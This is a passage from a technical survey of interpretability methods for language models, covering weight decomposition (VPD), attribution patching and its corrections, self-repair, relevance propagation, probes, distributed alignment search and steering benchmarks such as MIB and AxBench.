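- An extra penalty makes one component that is important half the time more expensive than two that are each important a quarter of the time. Without it, unrelated computations can end up sharing a component.

The adversary is used because random masks can badly underestimate the worst-case error. With 100 pairs like A and B, all of importance 0, random masks give an expected squared error of about 17, while keeping every A and removing every B gives 10,000.

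VPD ended up with about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for a given token. The decomposed model's cross-entropy depended on which components stayed on:

| Components kept | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Random masks leave the unneeded components on at about half strength on average, so the 2.94 result is a better test of whether the needed ones are enough. This is a 21% drop in the typical probability of the correct token. The team found that training on that setting easily closed the gap, but they left it out because good reconstruction on one fixed combination would not show that the components capture more of the original computation.

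The adversary can still break the decomposition. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks and 25 after 160 steps. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so these masks make the model confidently wrong. Bushnaq's team wants more robustness, but not complete robustness, because circuits in superposition add a little noise even when inactive, and an unrestricted adversary could keep all the noise that pushes in one direction and remove the rest.

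### What happens when terms are added or dropped

The team reports that using both of SPD's output terms worked better than using either alone, because together they covered a wider variety of interventions. Dropping the adversarial loss from VPD did more harm. The adversary could then find masks that made the output worse than random guessing, and the damage was greatest when the unneeded components were mostly off.

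In a further experiment, adding a local loss on hidden activations reduced the activation error under random masks from 0.41 to 0.33, so the output losses had already achieved most of what direct training could. The main run leaves this loss out because matching the activations perfectly would mean reproducing noise that doesn't matter for the output.

Unlike the jointly trained transcoders, VPD performed similarly when the evaluation conditions changed. With only the MLP weights decomposed, its cross-entropy gap stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 nats whether the layers received original or altered activations or were replaced one at a time. The best transcoders still had smaller gaps than VPD in the setting they were trained for.

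However, fixing the sum of the weights did not make the components reproducible. The best matches between random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. These values are only slightly higher than those for per-layer transcoders trained on the output, and well below those for transcoders trained locally. The average for whole rank-one components was lower, at 0.28, partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions.

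In a small editing experiment, changing what one component writes made the model complete emoticons with "o". Low-rank adapters trained on 947 examples achieved the same effect while disturbing other predictions less. The emoticon example was cherry-picked.

### Compute and scale

VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each of the transcoders in the comparison. Most of the added compute probably comes from the network that predicts the importances. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training this network takes about twice as much compute as training the language model did, not counting the masked runs and the adversary.

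This network also takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the one the model is predicting, so the importances can reflect information the model didn't have. The adversary limits how much of this information can reach the output, because it can switch any unneeded component back on.

Another difficulty is separating two circuits that the model uses almost all the time. In a discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues say that doing so would lower the training loss in theory, but that they don't know whether the method can do it in practice.

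Related methods with different objectives have been applied to much larger models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites weight matrices as units that each read from and write to only a few coordinates. It covers models up to Qwen3.5-27B, about 400 times the size of VPD's model, and one variant uses only the weights and no data. The paper reports smaller circuits than learned sparse replacements produce at equal fidelity, but replacing a full model requires additional fine-tuning.

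*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) keeps the rank-one components and learned importances but uses them to approximate the output of each individual matrix. For a matrix W with input x, the reconstruction of Wx is ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c. Matching ŷ to Wx is a layer-local target because it doesn't depend on later layers. In the example with A and B, the components would have to account for the canceling activations to meet this target.

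## Attributing an output to parts of the model

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model, such as an attention head, neuron, SAE latent or whole layer, contributed to a particular output. They differ in how they treat the layers between that part and the output. The method that needs the least compute skips those layers, gradient methods replace them with a linear approximation, and activation patching reruns them for each part. Gradient estimates usually agree well with patching for attention heads but often poorly for MLP outputs and the residual stream, so they are better for choosing which parts to test than for deciding which parts matter.

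### Four methods in order of cost

Most of these methods compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a city. Let m be a number computed from the output, usually the difference between the logits of two possible answers. Let aᵢ be the activation of part i on the original prompt and aᵢ′ its activation on the contrasting prompt.

Direct logit attribution needs only the original prompt. Because the residual stream is a running sum, fixing the normalization factor splits each logit into one term per component. Up to a constant:

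logit of token t = Σᵢ (wₜ · Cᵢ) / S

Cᵢ is the output of component i, wₜ is the vector for token t in the model's last matrix, and S is the normalization factor from the original run. Each term is one component's direct effect. This effect is nearly a layer-local score because it excludes what later layers do with Cᵢ.

Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient:

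estimateᵢ = (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∇m(aᵢ)

This is a first-order estimate, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every part at once.

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over Z points on the straight line from aᵢ to aᵢ′:

estimateᵢ = (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · (average of ∇m over the Z points)

The number of passes depends on which values the method moves along the line. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested two versions. One moves the input embeddings and takes about Z passes in total, while the other moves the activations layer by layer and takes about Z passes per layer.

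Activation patching measures the effect itself:

effectᵢ = m(run with aᵢ′ in place of aᵢ) − m(original run)

It needs a separate forward pass for each part. In the table, a forward pass counts as one unit, a backward pass counts as two, and Z = 5. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

| Method | Passes for N parts | Units for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 1 |
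| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | About Z forward and Z backward | 15 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | About Z forward and Z backward per layer | 180 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 forward | 146 |

For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, exact patching takes less compute than the layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients, so there is little reason to approximate. Approximation becomes worthwhile when there are many more parts. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each of them at a single token takes 36,864 passes, while the gradient methods need no more passes than they did for the heads. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token input.

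### When the gradient is flat

The function y = min(1, x) rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. If x changes from 2 to 0, y falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change in y. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from x = 2 to x = 0, which is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x of −2 gives the correct change in y of −1.

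| Change in x | True change in y | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that the same flat region can also make an estimate too large. Integrated gradients is exact only with enough points. With five points at x = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8.

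Attention has flat regions like this. A head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each earlier token, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose the score, measured relative to the other keys, falls from 5 to −5. The attention weight falls by 0.987, but the gradient at 5 predicts a fall of only 0.066. Kramár and colleagues correct this in an improved method, AtP*, which recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

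Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a curvature term instead. If δ is the change in the activation and B is the matrix of second derivatives of m, the corrected estimate is:

∇m · δ + ½ δᵀBδ

In the sigmoid example, this predicts a fall of 0.394, still less than half the true fall. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.994. The correction works only if it uses the curvature of the whole network. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the error was larger than with no correction.

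### How often cheap scores mislead

The answer depends mostly on the type of part. *RelP* provides the clearest comparison. Its method, also called RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, which a later subsection explains. *RelP* tests eight models on 100 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), where the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna".

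More recently, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The table gives ranges, with medians in parentheses where there are several models or tasks.

| Test | Parts | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RelP*, correlation with patching | Attention outputs | 0.40 to 0.98 (0.94) | 0.57 to 0.99 (0.96) |
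| Same | MLP outputs | 0.01 to 0.91 (0.50) | 0.62 to 0.99 (0.96) |
| Same | Residual stream | 0.23 to 0.75 (0.69) | 0.55 to 0.97 (0.88) |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, correlation | Selected layers of π0.5 | 0.09 | |
| Kramár and colleagues, rank | Queries and keys | Many important ones ranked too low | |
| Same | Neurons | A few important ones ranked far too low | |
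| Zhang and Wang, error on the five largest effects | Attention heads | 7% to 69% (29%) | |

Attribution patching works best on attention outputs, but even there the correlation was only 0.46 in GPT-2 Large and 0.40 in Qwen2-7B. A likely reason for the poor results on the residual stream is that replacing all of it is a much larger change than replacing one head's output. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, also blames normalization, which makes the effect of such a change far from linear.

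RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the evidence comes from one task, and the correlations for Qwen2-7B were still only 0.55 to 0.62. A correlation is also unaffected by errors that scale every estimate by the same factor, and a few large effects can dominate it.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors as a share of the range of true effects. Errors were between 15% and 22% for IOI, but between 42% and 69% for completing facts. On the factual task with Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had an error of 52%, while integrated gradients and the five-step curvature correction each had an error of 41%. With enough steps, the latter two methods should converge to the exact effect of patching a head. Since they agree with each other but not with patching, the results suggest that some of the measured error on facts comes from something other than curvature.

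### Missed parts and false alarms

A false negative is an important part with a low score, and a false positive is an unimportant part with a high one. Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives by patching every part to measure its true effect, then comparing the true ranks with the estimated ones. In Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives among attention parts were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation.

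Other false negatives came from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's logit by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time removing the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This also raises the scores of parts whose effects do cancel, which is acceptable if exact patching follows.

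Kramár's team checked this explanation on the three neurons that improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also varied between prompts, so the extra passes helped less when the team averaged over many prompts.

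*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out another way softmax can hide important parts. When one attention score falls, softmax shifts weight from that token to others. If those tokens carry the same information, the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero, even though the head relies on that information.

False positives have received less attention. Kramár and colleagues did not count them, because each one can be identified with a single pass of exact patching. Zhang and Wang's main error measure can't detect them either, since it covers only the five parts with the largest true effects. But their comparisons of fixed-length lists give some indication of false positives, because whenever an important part drops off such a list, a less important one takes its place.

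On GPT-2 IOI, the top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the 20 most important heads. In the same model, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. On GPT-2's Greater-Than task, which requires a number larger than another in the text, the top five heads by attribution patching included, on average, 3.5 of the five most important heads.

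The π0.5 study found a more serious false alarm. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but exact patching showed a negative effect.

### Accurate scores and good circuits

Circuit research, like the interaction graphs and transcoder attribution graphs described earlier, needs scores for the connections between parts. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits by keeping only the highest-scoring connections and giving the rest their values from the contrasting prompt. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained at different circuit sizes. An overall score of 0 means the circuits matched the full model at every size.

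They also built a small model with a known circuit for IOI. The last column shows how reliably each method ranked this model's true connections above the others. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
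| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 Small and badly everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues suggest they used too few examples for it because it is slow. Too few examples would add noise, but a score of 0.28 on the known circuit is well below chance, which points to a systematic problem. Their other explanation is that exact patching measures each connection alone, while a circuit requires cutting many at once. Attribution patching also treats connections separately, so this doesn't explain why it did better than exact patching.

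Integrated gradients over the inputs had the best average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods' scores improved results in a later competition on the same benchmark. Another team found that some connections scored positive on some samples and negative on others. A method that included filtering out these unstable connections did well on most tasks, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

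Estimating the effects of individual components and finding a circuit are separate goals. The interaction-aware method achieved state-of-the-art results for finding circuits in its own evaluation, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it contributes to the answer without acting through later layers. Its total effect is the change in the answer when the component is removed, including any changes in what later layers do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, even though removing a component eliminates its direct effect and might also damage later computations. The two measures were poorly correlated except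 in late layers.

The reason is self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for the removal of an earlier one. In one example, McGrath's team removed an attention layer. The attention layer two layers later then contributed more to the answer, and MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation for a single head as:

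self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads showed partial repair on average, but the amount varied between tokens from almost none to more than the direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. They conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data.

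They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalization alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, for a total of −0.21. A 2% change in length can therefore account for all the repair in the example above.

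Self-repair can come from a component that always cancels part of an earlier one's output, not only from a backup that switches on when something breaks. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts 60% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.4, because the subtraction disappears too. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 1, while attribution patching correctly gives 0.4, since its gradient passes through the MLP. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in a four-layer transformer, where later components erase what earlier ones wrote and make direct scores misleading.

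In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most self-repair works this way. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to their values for a statement of the opposite class, and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions changed. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main neurons even in the undisturbed model.

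The team chose the directions because they write words related to truth or falsity, and tested them mainly on this one task, so the proportion may not hold for other tasks. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they examined. This is consistent with the 30% figure, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

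### Passing credit back by fixed rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output as a total amount of credit and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, a fixed rule divides a unit's credit among its inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted LRP to transformers, states the central requirement that the total stays the same at every layer. One common rule counts only positive contributions:

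Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺] · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the credit of unit j, aᵢ is the activation of input i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight from i to j, with negative weights set to zero.

Sixt and colleagues proved a serious flaw in rules like this in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Passing credit through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Apart from special cases, the product of many such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes ⅔ of its credit to the matching unit below and ⅓ to the other. After five layers, credit that started entirely on one unit is split almost evenly between the two.

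| Layers passed | All credit starts on unit 1 | All credit starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters, so an image classifier's explanation for "cat" would look almost the same as its explanation for "dog". Randomizing the weights of the later layers would barely change the explanation either, because the layers near the input determine the common direction.

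*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that the proof doesn't cover every method with this problem. Guided backpropagation, for example, is also insensitive to changes in the weights, but it doesn't multiply nonnegative matrices. The paper gives an explanation with weaker assumptions and notes that many insensitive methods still do well in tests that cover up parts of the input. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the randomization tests. Passing one isn't enough to show that a method works, since a method that returned random noise would also pass. But the rank-1 result still rules out using the methods it covers to find out what later layers do.

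The rules for transformers mostly avoid discarding negative contributions, so the proof does not apply to them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the efficient form, which multiplies the input by a gradient with altered derivatives at certain steps and takes one backward pass. Early versions were incomplete. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), they left out the step that passes credit back through the MLPs. The RelP experiments used four rules:

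- Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.
- In normalization, the denominator counts as a constant. Otherwise a vector that only changes in length has no effect after normalization, and its credit disappears.
- The activation function GELU has the form x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. The rule treats Φ(x) as a constant.
- Where a model multiplies two signals x and g, each gets half the credit. Ordinary gradients would give xg to both and count the product twice.

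Some LRP methods also hold the attention weights constant, but RelP did not.

For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is the average slope between the current input and zero. It is therefore accurate only to the extent that zero is a good stand-in for the contrasting input. For y = min(1, x) at x = 2, the ratio is ½. RelP correctly predicts that y changes by −1 when x falls from 2 to 0, but it predicts a change of −0.25 when x falls from 2 to 1.5, although y stays the same. It also misses neurons that switch on. When the input to GELU rises from −3 to 3, the output rises by about 3, but RelP predicts a rise of 0.008 because the ratio at −3, Φ(−3), is nearly zero.

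### Screening cheaply and confirming by intervention

Cheap scores and exact patching work well together because they fail in different ways. A sensible procedure, which largely follows Kramár and colleagues, is:

1. Choose a contrasting prompt and an output measure that isolate the behavior.
2. Score every part with one gradient pass. RelP is probably the better choice for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and queries and keys need the exact softmax.
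3. Patch the highest-scoring parts exactly, which removes the false positives.
4. Patch random subsets of the remaining parts to look for false negatives.
5. Patch the selected parts together, because individual effects may not add up.

Step 4 uses subsets because testing single parts is a weak check. If 300 randomly chosen parts all have small effects, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the rest have large ones. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is more than 300 neurons. Kramár's team patches each remaining part with a fixed probability in every run, then compares the average effect of runs that include a given part with runs that don't. Every run gives information about every part, and a statistical test puts an upper limit on the largest effect the screening missed. The limit assumes that the effects of different parts roughly add up.

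Zhang and Wang propose a different check, which divides the curvature term by the first-order estimate and treats a large ratio as a warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. They then use the curvature term to correct the estimates for the flagged heads. They count two backward passes per head for this correction, and the warning score needs the same calculation. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head, so measuring the effect exactly takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

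*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that on one GPT-2 task, four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error. The remaining errors on a prompt tend to share a sign. The paper's method therefore patches a small sample of parts, adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and uses the remaining patches on the highest-scoring parts. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the patches on the highest-scoring parts, at the same running time.

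Adding the same number to every unmeasured score doesn't change the order of those scores, so it can't show which important part the screening missed. Corrections learned for each part are more useful when the goal is to estimate a part's average effect over many prompts. On factual completion, they cut the error of these averages by 75% to 79%.

### What patching can get wrong

Activation patching correctly measures the effect of an intervention, but that effect may not reveal what a part does. Suppose y = max(a, b), and both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Replacing either input alone with its contrasting value leaves y at 1, so both look unimportant, but replacing both lowers y to 0. Patching either input in the other direction, from the original prompt into the contrasting one, raises y from 0 to 1 and so detects its effect. The subset test also misses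 this kind of redundancy when the subsets are small, since few of them will contain both parts.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average. Ahmad and colleagues show that, with either method, the amount of relevant signal removed varies between prompts, and that zero ablation can push a neuron well past its value for the opposite answer. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head could raise the correct token's logit solely because of normalization. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many types of intervention produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, which makes their effects harder to interpret.

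Patching part of an activation, such as a single direction, can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how common this is. It also cites evidence that patching effects include interactions, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. Patching between two very different prompts can therefore produce a large effect that is weak evidence about either activation alone.

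The contrasting prompt determines what patching measures. In the IOI task, swapping the two names tests how the model tells the giver from the recipient. Replacing a name with a random one tests how the model favors a name from the text over one that never appeared, which Mueller and colleagues note is a different task.

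## Locating and steering a known concept

Researchers often want to find or change a model's representation of a particular concept, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They can fit a linear probe to labels and stored activations from one layer, which is a local objective. They can also use distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps part of an activation between prompts and trains on the model's output. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, while DAS can find a direction that changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally take.

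### Probes and distributed alignment search

A linear probe predicts a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, from an activation h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

probe loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and training adjusts w and b. The gradient with respect to w is (p − y)h, so nothing after the chosen layer influences the probe.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS, which starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis might be that the model works out the position of the correct option and then copies the letter at that position. A researcher runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then replaces part of the base activation:

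h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

DAS loss = −log P(y* | base prompt, h′)

R has k perpendicular columns of unit length, which span the learned subspace. The target y* is the answer the hypothesized algorithm would give for the base prompt if the concept had its value from the source prompt. For example, if the correct option comes first in the base prompt and third in the source prompt, y* is the letter of the base prompt's third option. The gradient passes back through all the later layers to R, and the model's weights stay frozen. The researcher chooses k, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the altered model answers y*.

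### Information the model doesn't use

An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe's loss doesn't depend on what the later layers do. In the earlier two-direction example, u could separate two classes perfectly, and a probe would find it even though u has no effect on the output. This matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect the concept.

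Even if the model uses the concept, the probe's direction may be poor for changing it. Suppose the activation is h = (c + n, n), where c is the concept's value, 1 or −1, and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover c, so its direction w points along (1, −1). But changing the concept from −1 to 1 moves the activation by (2, 0). Adding a multiple of w would also change the second coordinate, and therefore whatever n represents. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives the right direction, because n cancels out.

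The two directions can be much further apart than the 45 degrees in this example. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites a finding by Galeone and colleagues that directions for detecting a concept are nearly perpendicular to directions for steering it.

### Locating concepts in MIB

The MIB benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues also used to compare circuits, has a separate track for locating concepts. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, school science questions (ARC), two-digit addition, facts about cities, and IOI. Mueller's team tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on every task except IOI, for which they used GPT-2 Small. They also tested Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the color questions.

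The table compares DAS with swapping individual coordinates of the activation ("neurons"), latents from public SAEs, or the whole activation. It gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Concept and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of correct option, colors, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
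| Position of correct option, ARC, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of correct option, ARC, Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| City's continent, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average for every concept except the carried digit in Gemma. In every comparison that included SAE latents, they averaged lower than neurons.

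However, Mueller's team chose which neurons or latents to swap by training a mask on the same output-based target that DAS uses, with the same labels, so this isn't a comparison of local and output-based training. The differences come from the directions available to each method, since DAS can choose any direction and a mask has to select from a fixed set.

A high score at one layer can also be uninformative. Swapping the whole activation transferred the correct letter 100% of the time at the best layer, probably because the model had already computed its answer by that layer and the swap replaced it.

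Low scores are hard to interpret too. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may represent it nonlinearly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also used the variant that learns k to search for a carried digit in two versions of a model that adds four-digit numbers. The swaps produced the right altered answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. Overfitting can't be the main reason, because the scores were also low on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%).

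### Steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, a choice that should have favored SAEs, and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each concept.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, they added a multiple of each method's vector to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

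| Method | Use of labels | Objective | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent chosen by description | None | Local | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection score | To choose the latent | Local | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | To fit the direction | Local | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | To fit the direction | Local | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Fixed vector trained on output | To fit the direction | Output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
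| ReFT-r1 | To fit the direction | Output | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoRA | To fine-tune the model | Output | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | None | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This is what the example with c and n would predict. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any of the vectors.

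### Separating labels from objectives

The two SAE rows show the effect of labels with the dictionary held fixed. Choosing latents by how well they detected the labeled concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Better labels can still help steering if used differently. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and described SAE latents with their own supervised procedure, and steering with those latents scored close to LoRA on AxBench. The locally trained dictionaries evidently contained useful steering directions that the original selection method did not pick.

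The effect of the objective is less clear, because the two vectors trained on the output had the best and worst steering scores of all the vectors. Both methods increase the probability of responses that contain the concept. The fixed vector is added to every activation:

h′ = h + w

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, adds s·w instead. The strength s is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h · w) over the text, and a penalty pushes the other values towards zero. The same vector w therefore has to both detect the concept and steer towards it.

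The fixed vector's poor result may come from how the team scaled it. They trained it at one strength, then tested it, like the other vectors, multiplied by a range of factors. They also left its length unrestricted because it was hard to steer with at unit length. AxBench therefore shows that training on the output can more than double the steering score of the best local vector, but it does not show that the objective alone is enough.

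Neither benchmark includes dictionaries trained without labels but with information about the output. Two such methods from earlier sections, g-SAEs and Kaneko's transcoders, steered better than locally trained dictionaries in their developers' own tests. This suggests that training with information about the output can improve steering even without labels.

### The dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that searching for a direction by its effect on the output can also go wrong, by combining a direction that carries the concept but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive.

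Suppose h = (h₁, h₂). The concept sets h₁ to −1 or 1, the output equals h₂, and h₂ is always 0 on real inputs. The model doesn't use the concept, so the output is always 0. Now swap part of the activation from a source with h₁ = 1 into a base with h₁ = −1:

| Part swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

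For the last row, the unit vector is v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the swap adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the base. The difference in h₁ therefore changes h₂, and the output changes as if the model had been using the concept.

Training on the output finds this direction. For a unit vector at angle θ to the h₁ axis, the output after the swap is 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A probe would instead find h₁, which locates the information but does not show whether or how the model uses it.

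Makelov's team found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for information about the position of the names, both in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activations have no effect on later computation.

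The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's logit preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Part swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
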